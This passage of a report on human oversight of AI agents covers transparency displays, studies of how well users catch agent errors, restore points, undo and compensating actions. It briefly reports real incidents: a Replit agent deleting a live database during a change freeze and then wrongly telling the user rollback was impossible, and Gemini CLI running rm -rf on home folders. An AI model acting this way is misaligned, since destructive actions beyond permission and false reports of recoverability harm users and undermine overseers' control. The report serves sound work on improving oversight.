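The model mainly concerns reasons and expectations, and doesn't specify how large a step to report or when to tell the user. But the third level could be especially useful to people who delegate work, because they can check an expected result without following the method. For example, a bookkeeper who must keep all 240 invoices would see at once that an expected result of 229 is wrong.

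### What experiments with the model found

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments that compared displays with more and less information about an automated system. Eight used the three-level model, and about half had military settings. More information tended to improve people's performance. Its effect on their situation awareness ranged from clear improvement to none. Only two studies found that it increased workload, so extra information doesn't necessarily overwhelm people. Twelve studies used participants who weren't experts in the work, and some samples were small.

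In one set of experiments in the review, licensed nuclear plant operators responded faster to problems and detected more of them when displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components. In a later experiment, an agent started up the whole plant and the operators had separate screens describing its activities. This time they detected fewer deviations and checked less. The screens may have drawn their attention away from the plant. If so, products that put an agent's commentary in one panel and its work in another could have the same problem.

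Better overall performance can also hide a weakness in catching errors. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. An automated adviser recommended one and was wrong a fifth of the time. The less detailed display showed how much weight the adviser gave to speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. The more detailed one also showed how it had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. If the adviser overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph, so a careful student could have found the mistake.

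In the first of two experiments, people accepted 92 percent of correct recommendations with the detailed display and 88 percent with the simpler one. The detailed display did not help them reject incorrect ones. When the researchers pooled six of their experiments, more detail led to faster decisions, lower workload and greater trust. It again helped people accept good advice but not reject bad advice. Rejecting bad actions is the more important skill for somebody supervising an agent.

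Some experiments find that reasons help people resist bad advice. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants guided a simulated convoy while an agent recommended detours. When they knew only about their current route, seeing the agent's reasons made them less likely to accept a wrong recommendation, but adding ambiguous information made them complacent again. In a second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route, and the agent's reasons made little difference. Reasons may therefore help most when people have little other information.

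The kind of information matters as well as the amount. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that information about an automated system's confidence didn't improve people's decisions. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* found that people decided faster and reported lower workload with a high level of extra information than with a medium level, so a shorter display isn't always easier to use.

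In the vehicle studies, people judged one recommendation at a time, but an agent's run is a long chain of actions, any of which may contain a mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested displays of such runs in three studies with employees of a large technology company.

### Errors missed in a long trace

In the first study, twelve people used Magentic-UI, whose trace lists every action with screenshots and summaries. Each ran three tasks at once: adding a pizza to an online basket, collecting all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

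| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 9 | 1 |
| Tuna recipes | 10 | 5 |
| Aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

These figures combine the agent's mistakes with people's failure to correct them, so they aren't detection rates. The aquarium task comes closer to measuring detection. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

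More detail in a trace doesn't help users when the detail is false. In the failed pizza attempt, the trace listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, although the basket held only two. A detailed trace can also leave out an error. In the recipe task, the agent usually went wrong because it didn't scroll down to a section of the page, and the trace had no entry for this omission.

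Timing mattered too. The agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, which affected the price. Only two people noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Everyone else would have had to find the assumption in the trace afterwards. Nine participants found parts of the display wordy, repetitive or hard to follow, and many looked mainly at the final answer. One participant saw that the agent was "not on the official website, which kinda defeats the point" but decided to trust it anyway.

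### A flowchart, citations and a checklist

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed three shorter displays. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display was a short written justification with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots. The checklist showed the requirements for a correct answer, marked which ones the agent had met, and listed the agent's assumptions.

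Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged finished runs with each display. The full trace was always available beside it.

| Display | Wrong results judged properly | Correct results judged properly | Average time on a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The checklist did best, but the comparison is rough. Each display came with different tasks, so the checklist's errors may have been easier to spot. The percentages imply 23 judgements of wrong results per display, so the checklist beat the flowchart by six judgements. For four of the six wrong results, the researchers also counted "insufficient information to confirm" as a proper answer. That is reasonable, since users shouldn't rely on an answer they can't confirm, but being unable to confirm an answer isn't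 quite the same as finding the error.

People also took longest with the checklist, and they consulted the full trace eight times when using it, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some did so because the checklist showed too little about how the agent had worked. The extra work was inconvenient, but it may have helped them find errors.

One participant valued the checklist because it showed what the agent couldn't find, whereas the other displays suggested unjustified confidence. On average, participants liked the checklist best and the full trace least. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the full trace came first.

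### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

The redesign in the third study combined the checklist with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve participants each judged four runs with the redesign and four with the standard trace, and they could also search the web. The redesign raised their confidence but did not help them catch more errors.

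| | Standard trace | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching an error (out of 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when missing an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The redesign saved about 40 seconds per error caught, though with so few people this could be chance. The most worrying result is that confidence rose among people who missed an error, but the margin of error only just excludes no difference.

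Many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, so they might rely on the display more at work than in the study. Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to check, such as a sum, and miss errors elsewhere.

Completeness was especially hard to judge. One question asked which of Apple's directors hadn't held top executive jobs when they joined the board. The correct answer had three names, but the agent gave only one of them. Checking that name would have shown that it was correct, but not that two others were missing. One participant said of the agent's searches in general, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

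### How a reasonable process creates false confidence

In the second study, half of the participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." The process may well have been reasonable, but the agent could still have carried out a step badly, for example by opening the right page and missing half of it.

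A summary makes this kind of error harder to see because it lists the agent's steps but omits how the agent carried them out. "Grouped the invoices, looked for duplicates, removed them" could describe either a sound run or the bookkeeper's faulty one. Suppose that 95 percent of sound runs and 90 percent of faulty ones look reasonable in summary. If half of all runs are faulty, a reasonable-looking summary raises the probability that a run is sound from 50 percent to only 51 percent (0.95 ÷ 1.85).

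Users can still spot a missing step by looking at the agent's process. In one task, the agent had to find Yellowstone hikes recommended by people with children, and a participant noticed that it had never checked whether the reviewers had children. A process summary is therefore more useful for catching planning errors than execution errors.

Supporting evidence can mislead in the same way. Some participants accepted wrong answers because the display showed a screenshot for every point they could think of. A screenshot can prove that the agent visited a page, but not that it read the page correctly or that no better source existed.

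The researchers wrote the summaries and checklists by hand, following the agent's own account even where it was wrong. A product would have to generate them automatically, which could introduce further errors. The studies covered only questions with a right answer, so they don't show how well people would notice an unwanted deletion or purchase.

### When people want more detail

*Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is a study of what users want to see, by researchers from Apple and Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers first reviewed nine agents and interviewed eight practitioners. They then had 20 employees of a large technology company give instructions to what appeared to be a browser agent but was a researcher controlling the mouse from another room. The tasks were booking holiday accommodation or shopping online,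 and some included an ambiguous request, a mistake, a payment or a conversation with a stranger.

Nearly everyone wanted the agent's actions to be visible on the screen, but they generally agreed that they wouldn't watch them all, since that would save little time. The amount of detail they wanted depended on four things:

- **Decisions.** They wanted to hear about points where the agent had to choose. One saw no value in reports like "there's only one button and I'm clicking on it".
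- **Risk.** They wanted live information, and a chance to refuse, before purchases that couldn't be cancelled or messages to other people. Some would let an agent buy a pizza without asking but not something expensive.
- **Familiarity.** One participant would want to go step by step when registering a bus card for the first time, although little was at stake.
- **Attention.** People who planned to do something else meanwhile wanted a short summary at the end. They still wanted to know about problems as they arose.

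They also wanted the agent to point out when it changed an agreed plan. Some suggested that it could detect whether the user was present, ask more questions if so, and otherwise make low-risk decisions alone and report them later. For risky actions, they wanted it to hand control back even if nobody was there.

Cheng and colleagues measured which displays people prefer, but not whether those displays help them notice mistakes. People also may not act on their preferences. In the first vehicle experiment, participants could choose the detailed display for each mission. They chose it for 40 percent of high-risk missions and 37 percent of low-risk ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They chose it more often for missions that looked difficult. High risk in that experiment meant losing more of a small bonus, so people might be more careful with a large payment from their own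 account.

### The dispute over Claude Code's hidden file names

In early 2026, Anthropic changed how its coding agent reports the files it reads. Feedbagel's *Anthropic's Claude Code Update Hides File Access Details, Drawing Developer Criticism* reports that version 2.1.20 replaced the name of each file and the number of lines read with a single line such as "Read 3 files", which users could expand with a keyboard shortcut.

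Many developers objected. According to Briefly's *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*, they used the names to check security, confirm that the agent was looking in the right place and review earlier work. One wrote that seeing what the agent was reading "helps me catch mistakes early". The head of Claude Code defended the change as a simplification that let people focus on diffs and command output.

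Diffs and commands deserve more space than file reads, because reading a file changes nothing. But file names take up very little room, and they can help users notice that an agent has misunderstood a request before it changes anything. A summary like "Read 3 files" omits the names and keeps only the count, which few people need.

Anthropic responded by changing "verbose" mode, a setting for fuller output. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote on the forum Hacker News (as bcherny) that the mode would now show file names again but keep other details behind the shortcut. This gave users a middle level between a bare count and full detail. One user in the same discussion had often used the names to interrupt the agent and give it more context, and still wanted a separate setting for them.

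A similar argument arose over the model's reasoning. Claude Code stopped showing it by default "since most people don't look at it", Cherny explained. Hiding it also made responses faster. The model still reasoned, and users could turn the summaries back on. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report from workshops in London, describes developers who felt pushed out of the programming process and noted that the reasoning had disappeared.

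Cherny's claim fits what Dhanorkar and colleagues heard from developers, most of whom never deliberately read an agent's reasoning. But how often people read the reasoning is a poor measure of its value for oversight. A user might ignore it in 99 runs and need it in the hundredth. The stronger reason to hide it is that an agent's stated reasons can be wrong and still persuade users. These accounts of the two disputes don't report how many mistakes people caught before and after the changes.

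### Overviews that open into detail

The remedy users request most often is a short overview with details on demand, which designers call progressive disclosure. It suits people who want to step away and catch up later. The redesign that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested is a sophisticated version of it.

Its weakness is that users have to know when to open the details. A participant in the first Magentic-UI study described starting with the summary and looking further only after seeing "signs of inaccuracy". If the summary omits those signs, users won't know to look further. The bookkeeper would have reason to click on "Deleted 11 rent invoices" but not on "Removed duplicates". Designers should therefore put an action's consequences in the overview and its method in the details.

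Opening details also takes effort, and some people won't do it even when it takes one click. In the second vehicle experiment, participants could open the detailed display with a single click. They did so in 43 percent of missions on average, and 21 of the 88 never did. Collapsed text is a bigger obstacle for people who use screen readers, which read text aloud. These users can't glance at a hidden list of files, and switching to the full output may mean listening to a lot they don't need.

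### Detail that depends on the action

A display can also show more detail about some actions than others. Software can recognise many deletions, payments and outgoing messages from the tool call, so it could report each of these on its own line and group the routine work. The bookkeeper might see "Sorted 229 invoices" as one line and the names of all eleven deleted files below it. The user wouldn't have to choose anything, and fewer routine lines would surround the important ones.

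Grouping actions by type, like approval rules, can miss a deletion inside a script. It also can't easily identify the decisions that Cheng's participants cared about, because the agent must first recognize that it is making one. In the aquarium task, the agent could have reported that it was estimating a price, since it had searched for the real one and failed to find it. But the bookkeeper's agent may never have considered that two invoices for the same amount could be separate bills.

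Showing more information about risky actions doesn't always make them safer either. The convoy experiments suggest that ambiguous information can make people defer to the agent, and the vehicle experiments suggest that long explanations mainly help people accept correct advice. For a deletion, the file names and whether anyone can restore the files probably matter more than the agent's reasons.

### Levels that users set

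Letting users choose the level of detail is the easiest way to accommodate different tastes. Claude Code's verbose mode is one example, and Anthropic's *Week 34 · August 17–21, 2026* (2026) introduces another, a "Concise" output style. Users also have information that the software lacks, such as whether they have done a task before.

The vehicle experiments give little reason to think that letting people choose how much detail to see improves oversight. Tatasciore and colleagues had expected people to read the detailed display more carefully if they had asked for it. But people were no more accurate when they could choose the display than when they had either one all the time, and in the first experiment they found the work more demanding when they could choose. The participants were students who had just learned the task, so a developer who uses file names every day may choose better.

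A setting can also outlast the situation that prompted it. A bookkeeper might choose short reports for a month of routine filing, then forget to change the setting before asking the agent to delete files. User-set levels would be safer if they controlled only how much routine detail appears, so that even the shortest report listed every file the agent deleted, every message it sent and every payment it made.

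## Restore points, undo and actions that cannot be reversed

Even with a good display, users will miss some unwanted actions. If they can reverse the damage afterwards, noticing late may be good enough.

### Four ways to put things right

Undoing a step reverses one action and leaves the rest of the work unchanged. Returning to a restore point brings back a whole saved state, which removes every change made after the save. A compensating action offsets the effect of an earlier action without removing that action. In repair by hand, a person uses other sources to rebuild what is missing.

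| What the agent did | Undo the step | Return to a restore point | Compensating action | Repair by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed an invoice | Change the name back | Every file gets its old name back | Not needed | Look up the old name in the log |
| Deleted a rent invoice | Works if the software kept a copy | Works if the save covered the folder | Download a new copy from the landlord's website | Search a backup or ask the landlord |
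| Changed a total | Put the old value back | The whole spreadsheet goes back, including later edits | Add a correcting entry | Recalculate from the invoices |
| Emailed the supplier | Possible for a few seconds if the mail program delays sending | No effect on the supplier's inbox | Send a correction | Telephone the supplier |

A log entry for a rename contains the old and new names, which is enough to reverse it. Software can undo a deletion only if it copied the file first, because the log entry contains only the file's name.

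*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent called OpenDev, whose software lists every file the agent creates, modifies or deletes and keeps the earlier contents. The undo command reverses the latest change on the list. The list holds 50 operations, so it wouldn't reach back to the start of a run that renames 229 invoices. It also covers only changes the agent makes with its own file tools. The bookkeeper's agent deleted the rent invoices with the command `rm`, so the deletion wouldn't be on the list and the undo command couldn't reverse it.

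### Three depths of restore point

The shallowest kind of restore point saves the conversation and task state, including messages, tool results and the task list. Restoring it removes the mistaken work from the model's record but leaves the files as they are. If the bookkeeper restored only the conversation to its starting point, the agent would find 229 invoices in the folder and have no record of deleting eleven.

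A more complete restore point also saves files. Several coding agents do this with a shadow repository, a hidden version-control store separate from the user's own. It stores only one copy of each version of a file, so saving an unchanged file again takes almost no space.

The most complete kind of restore point saves a whole machine, including installed software, settings and running programs. Restoring it can reverse a changed setting or stop a program that the agent left running in the background. But it can't change other people's computers, so a supplier would still have any email the agent had sent.

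*Revisable by Design* (2026) uses the pair (Eₜ, Wₜ) to distinguish what an agent has in its context at time t from what its actions have changed in the world. Software can always return E to an earlier value, but whether it can do so for W depends on the actions. E and W also need to match, because an agent that returns to an old conversation but keeps the newer files will act on false information.

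### What current coding agents save

Most coding agents make restore points automatically. The details below come from documentation by Anthropic, GitHub and Tabnine, and from Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*, Salesforce's *Checkpoints* and Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*.

| Product | When it saves | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Before each user prompt | Omits changes made by shell commands, most edits by subagents and linked files |
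| VS Code (Microsoft) | Before each request | Doesn't reverse terminal commands, network requests, deployments or changes in outside services |
| Copilot CLI (GitHub) | As the agent responds to each prompt | Omits files over 10 MB and any turn that changes more than 500 files |
| Tabnine CLI | When the agent calls a file-editing tool | Shell commands trigger no save, and neither does anything else if the user has turned off approval requests |
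| Agentforce (Salesforce) | After every tool use, including commands | Covers the workspace and requires Git |
| Replit Agent | At milestones, such as a finished feature | Leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects it, and the live database needs a separate procedure |

Restore points most often miss changes made by shell commands, which is how the bookkeeper's agent deleted the invoices. In Claude Code, the bookkeeper could return to the prompt before the deletion, but this wouldn't bring the files back. Agentforce's design would do better because it would have saved the workspace after the last tool call before `rm`.

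Under Tabnine's rule, users whose agents act without advance review get no restore points, though they need them most. Cursor has a similar gap in the sessions a user is least likely to be watching. A reply in *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, a thread on Cursor's forum, explains that sessions running in the cloud or in the background have no restore button, by design.

### The argument for relying on restore points

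If users can reverse an unwanted action later, they don't have to notice it beforehand. For this to protect them, three premises must hold:

1. The restore point captures every effect that matters.
2. The user finds the fault while the restore point still exists.
3. Going back doesn't destroy good work done since.

### Whether restore points capture every effect

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: the software recorded the earlier state in full, the user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A sent email fails the third condition even if the user can delete it from their own account.

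The researchers sort agents' actions into five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Listing the invoices |
| Restorable | Putting back a recorded state | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Making a booking that the user can cancel for a fixed fee |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Deleting an invoice that only the landlord can replace |
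| Irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Sending confidential figures to the wrong supplier |

They applied these classes to 536 tools that agents can connect to, such as those for databases and payment services. Of the 203 tools that change something, they rated 31 restorable, 18 compensable, 39 hard to recover and 115 irreversible. The ratings are drafts. When one author reviewed 148 tools with AI assistance, only 75 ratings stayed the same. Most of the others moved closer to irreversible, so the drafts may make recovery look easier than it is.

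The same action can also belong to different classes in different circumstances. In one test, the researchers closed a browser tab containing unsaved text, then reopened it. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. A computer-use agent that closes a tab could therefore destroy a draft in one browser and do no harm in another, although the log would show the same action.

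Products sometimes restore less than users expect. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) describes a Kilo Code user who found that "revert" undid the main agent's edits but not those of its subagents. It also describes a user of Google's Gemini CLI who chose "allow always" for a package installation that had stalled. The agent then ran `rm -rf`, which deletes folders and everything in them, on the user's home folders. A restore point that tracks only changes made by file-editing tools can't reverse such a deletion.

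One remedy is to tell users what a revert did not restore. After a revert, Kilo now displays a banner that lists the changes undone in each file and warns the user if the conversation was rolled back but the files were not.

### Whether the user finds the fault in time

Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent restore points in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the last save. That is probably long enough to notice a fault that breaks a program, because somebody will try to run it. But a bookkeeper may not look for rent invoices until the accountant asks for them at the end of the year, when the copies may already be gone.

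The user also has to know that recovery is possible. In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's agent when it deleted a live database. According to Fortune (2025), the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and the deletion happened during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him that a rollback was impossible and that every version of the database was gone. He later discovered that "the rollback did work".

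So the data was recoverable, but the agent that deleted it had told the user otherwise. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that they would have challenged the agent's statement had they known what they now knew about AI. A more dependable safeguard is for the product itself to list the available restore points whenever an agent deletes something, because an agent can be as wrong about whether data is recoverable as about whether an action succeeded.

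Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a planning-only mode. Its current rollback leaves the database unchanged by default. This protects records that users have added since the save, but somebody who overlooks the option to restore the database too could restore their old code and still have damaged data.

### Whether going back destroys good work

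Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when somebody else edits a file after the agent does. They tried three ways of removing the agent's edit, each on four versions of a short text:

| Method | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Put back the saved file | Erased the later work in all 4 | Erased the later work in all 4 |
| Put it back only if nothing has changed since | Kept the later work but didn't undo the agent's edit | Kept the later work but didn't undo the agent's edit |
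| Merge three versions | Undid the agent's edit and kept the later work in all 4 | Kept the later work but didn't undo the agent's edit |

The merge compares the saved file, the agent's version and the current file. It reverses the changes between the saved file and the agent's version, and keeps the changes made since. When both sets of changes affect the same line, a person has to decide which words to keep. The four texts differed only in their characters and line endings, so the tests show how each method behaves but don't measure how often people lose work.

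Undoing an agent's action can erase another user's work. In a database test, an agent created a table and another user added a row to it. When the researchers undid the agent's action by deleting the table, they deleted the row too. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a check against the original state would have missed the loss.

This also happens in real products. Hapuarachchi describes a user of the coding agent Aider who ran its undo command on a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted changes. Rewinding GitHub's Copilot CLI now restores only files that Copilot changed, and skips any that no longer match what Copilot last wrote. But beside this description, GitHub's page still carries an older warning that rewinding resets the entire workspace, discards the user's own edits and deletes any files created since the save. This is likely to confuse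 people when they are trying to undo a mistake.

Skipping files can also leave the user with manual work. If the bookkeeper has corrected one cell in the spreadsheet since the agent's run, the software will skip the whole file, and the bookkeeper will have to find and reverse the agent's changes by hand.

A simpler protection is to let users undo a restore. Replit lets users roll forward to a later restore point, and Kilo offers a "redo" button until the user sends the next message. Users can then try a restore point, see what disappeared and change their minds.

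### What happened when people tried to recover

Hapuarachchi searched for public reports of recovery features in real use across 26 coding agents and 12 other systems for running agents. The search found 128 reports, counting at most one for each combination of product and feature. The run recovered fully in 19 reports and partly in 54. Recovery failed in 45, and the outcome was unclear in ten.

Features that restore an earlier state performed worst. Resuming from a restore point led to full recovery in one of 27 reports, and rolling back changes in one of 15. Logs led to full recovery in seven of 25 reports and never failed completely, because they helped people work out what to repair.

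These figures aren't failure rates, because in 98 of the 128 cases the only evidence from users was problem reports on GitHub, and people rarely file a report to say that undo worked. AI models also did the initial classification, though Hapuarachchi checked every final label. The reports do show that the gaps in the makers' documentation cause losses in practice.

### Compensating actions and sagas

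When an action cannot be reversed, a new action may offset its effect. Database researchers worked out a systematic way to do this in 1987. Databases normally group related changes into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. This works badly for long-running jobs, because other work may have to wait or start again. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting such a job into a series of small transactions, called a saga.

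Each transaction Tᵢ in a saga has a compensating action Cᵢ. The software runs T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ in order. If the step after Tₖ fails, it runs Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁. Suppose an agent reserves a venue, pays a caterer and then fails to book the speaker's flight. The software gets a refund from the caterer and then cancels the venue reservation. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

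A saga undoes completed steps by running compensating actions, which, unlike a restore point, don't return the world to its earlier state. A caterer whose booking is cancelled might keep the deposit, and may already have turned down other work. Some actions, such as revealing a secret, have no compensating action. The agent should therefore take such actions only with the user's approval, and after every step that might fail.

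Researchers have adapted sagas to AI agents. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, in which a model writes the compensating actions while building the workflow, and the system runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions and uses a severity score to decide whether to keep or reverse each group of actions.

Letting a model work out the compensation introduces new mistakes. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) notes that SagaLLM relies on a model to find the inputs for each compensating tool call. If the model picks the wrong order number, it could refund the wrong purchase. The risk is greater in long sessions with many retries, which is also when recovery is most likely to be needed.

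Sagas also start compensating when a step fails, but many unwanted actions succeed. The command that deleted the rent invoices finished normally, so it wouldn't have triggered any compensation. Someone would first have to notice that the deletion was wrong.

Few products offer compensation. Hapuarachchi, who co-wrote the RAC paper, examined 38 coding agents and other systems in practical use and found none that could offset an agent's effects in outside services. Two could clean up their own internal records after a failure. Recovery is rare in research too. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 offered any kind of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 include systems that only correct an agent's memory or undo a half-finished task, so even fewer can reverse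 a payment or a message.

### When the agent goes back by itself

Some research systems let the agent decide when to return to a restore point. The agent goes back because it is failing at its task, whereas a user goes back because the agent did something they didn't want, even though it may have completed the task.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, tested restore points on 82 engineering tasks, each with several requirements. Their system saves the conversation and the workspace files together at every decision the model makes. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier restore point and writes a note about what went wrong. The software restores both, then adds the note so that the agent doesn't repeat the mistake.

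With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 62.2 to 87.8 percent. The researchers also continued each of 50 runs in which an agent had become stuck, once letting the agent go back and once making it carry on from where it was. Agents completed 30 percent of the runs when they could go back and 8 percent when they could not.

Removing parts of the system showed how much each contributed:

| Version | Tasks completed |
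|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no going back | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the conversation but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restores the files but not the conversation | 65.9% |
| Restores both but keeps no note | 51.2% |

An agent did worse when its conversation was rewound but its files were not than when neither was rewound. Products that let users rewind only the conversation may have the same problem, although a user who knows about the mismatch could tell the agent.

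The choice of restore point affects how much work an agent loses when it undoes a mistake. In one case, an agent had repaired a program for astronomical images, then ran a tool with the wrong setting and overwrote six test files it was supposed to preserve. When the agent carried on from there, it recreated the files, but not exactly. When it restarted from the beginning, it got the originals back but lost its repairs, and failed 26 times. AgentRewind returned to the moment before the tool ran, so it recovered the files and kept the repairs.

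The results don't show how well users could undo unwanted actions. In the experiment, an automatic checker alerted the agent whenever a requirement was unmet. The bookkeeper's agent received no such alert, so nothing would have prompted it to go back. AgentRewind also restores only files in the workspace, so it can't reverse network requests or changes in outside services.

Restoring an agent to an earlier point can even make outside effects worse. If the agent returns to a point before it emailed the supplier, its restored conversation no longer contains the email, and it may send another. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in which an action succeeds but the confirmation never arrives. Despite its name, the benchmark mainly tests whether agents avoid repeating an action, not whether they can undo one.

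In the researchers' tests, two small models completed 83.5 percent of trials under normal conditions. When the confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 46.7 percent of the trials they could otherwise complete. Agents that simply tried again produced duplicate effects, such as a second charge, in 53 percent of trials. Three of the twelve tasks used services that could recognise a repeated request by its unique key, and none of these produced duplicates when agents sent the key. Larger commercial models showed a similar gap between completing tasks and recovering from faults. Products could reduce the risk after a rewind by keeping a list of messages and payments that isn't rewound with the conversation.

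### Whether undo makes people check less

Apparently no one has studied how people use undo with agents, or whether having it makes them check the agent's work less. Makers encourage users to rely on it. Replit tells users in its documentation that "you never have to worry about losing your work", although, according to the same page, a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default.

Because undo doesn't cover every action, users who check less when they have it could be worse off, even if total losses stay about the same. Suppose an agent attempts 100 unwanted actions, 30 of which would be irreversible. Without undo, the user stops 60 percent of them in advance, and 40 get through, including 12 irreversible ones. With undo, the user checks less and stops only 40 percent. Of the 60 that get through, 42 are reversible, and the user later finds and undoes half of those. That leaves 39 unwanted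 actions, almost as many as before, but 18 of them are irreversible, up from 12.

These numbers are invented, and undo might have the opposite effect, because people may look more closely at finished work when they can still reverse it. Researchers could test this by planting unwanted actions in agents' runs, some reversible and some not, and giving only half of the participants a restore button. They should mainly compare how many irreversible actions each group stopped before the agent took them.

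## How often people notice unwanted actions

Plans, approval requests, diffs, logs and restore buttons only help if someone notices the unwanted action.

### From an unwanted action to an intervention

An intervention depends on a chain of steps. With invented rates, 100 unwanted actions might fare like this:

| Step | Success rate | Actions users may still stop |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts an unwanted action | | 100 |
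| The interface makes it visible | 80% | 80 |
| The user sees it | 50% | 40 |
| The user understands that it is unwanted | 60% | 24 |
| The user stops or reverses it in time | 75% | 18 |

Users stop only 18 of the 100 actions, even though each step succeeds at least half the time (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.18). Each rate covers only the actions that passed the previous step, so the rates can be multiplied even if the steps influence one another.

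If users saw every action that the interface showed, 64 of the 100 unwanted actions would still get through. If the agent instead attempted half as many unwanted actions and the other rates stayed the same, only 41 would get through. When users catch so few unwanted actions, preventing them helps more than fixing the weakest step in catching them.

Users who understand the problem may still not act. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for a person to reduce a risk reliably: they must know about the risk and how to avert it, have an effective action available, be able to carry it out, and want to. Of these, products mostly provide the available action. OpenAI's announcement of an agent for ChatGPT, quoted by Data & Society (2026), told users they were "always in control" because they could interrupt the agent, take over its browser or stop it. But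 many people who tried the ordinary spreadsheet agent in Sabouri and colleagues' study were reluctant to send a correction, because the agent might redo everything and break the spreadsheet.

### Why checking seems pointless when faults are rare

Most of an agent's actions are fine, so most checks find nothing. Suppose one action in 1,000 is unwanted, checking an action takes ten seconds, and the user recognises 60 percent of the unwanted actions they check. Each unwanted action they caught would take more than four and a half hours of checking.

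If time is the only consideration, checking is worthwhile when p × d × L > t. Here p is the chance that an action is unwanted, d is the chance that a check catches it, L is the time it would take to repair the damage, and t is the time the check takes. In this example, L has to be more than about 4.6 hours, so checking would be worthwhile if the typical fault destroyed a year of records, but not if it misnamed a file. A confusing display makes checking less worthwhile because it lowers d and raises t.

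False alarms also discourage users. Suppose the same user refuses 2 percent of sound actions. Out of 10,000 actions, they would refuse six of the ten unwanted ones and about 200 sound ones, so only about 3 percent of their refusals would be right. They might reasonably conclude that their suspicions are nearly always wrong.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without much thought. The users checked less when they were in a hurry, when little seemed to be at stake, and when the system had been doing well. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some checked less deliberately, but others realised only afterwards that they had done so. One started checking again when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

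Checking less on unimportant tasks is sensible if the user can tell which tasks are unimportant. Tidying a folder would probably seem unimportant.

### Preventing problems and correcting them

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined prevention and correction separately. It compared four strategies for supervising an agent, in a study of 48 participants doing live web tasks. The strategies differed in how they divided work between the user and the agent and in how closely they involved the user.

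The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on whether users could correct them. The agent took fewer problematic actions with plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not help users as much in correcting such an action once it was visible.

A likely reason is that planning settles choices the agent would otherwise have to guess at. A user who has specified a refundable ticket doesn't need to catch the agent buying a non-refundable one. Planning doesn't make a bad click easier to recognise, and may even make it harder, since users who run into fewer problems have less reason to keep looking.

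This seems to conflict with the experiment by He and colleagues, in which editing made plans slightly worse on average. But He and colleagues used a much weaker model and simulated tasks, and they scored plans and final outcomes instead of counting problematic actions. Plans may prevent some missteps even if people are bad at fixing faulty ones.

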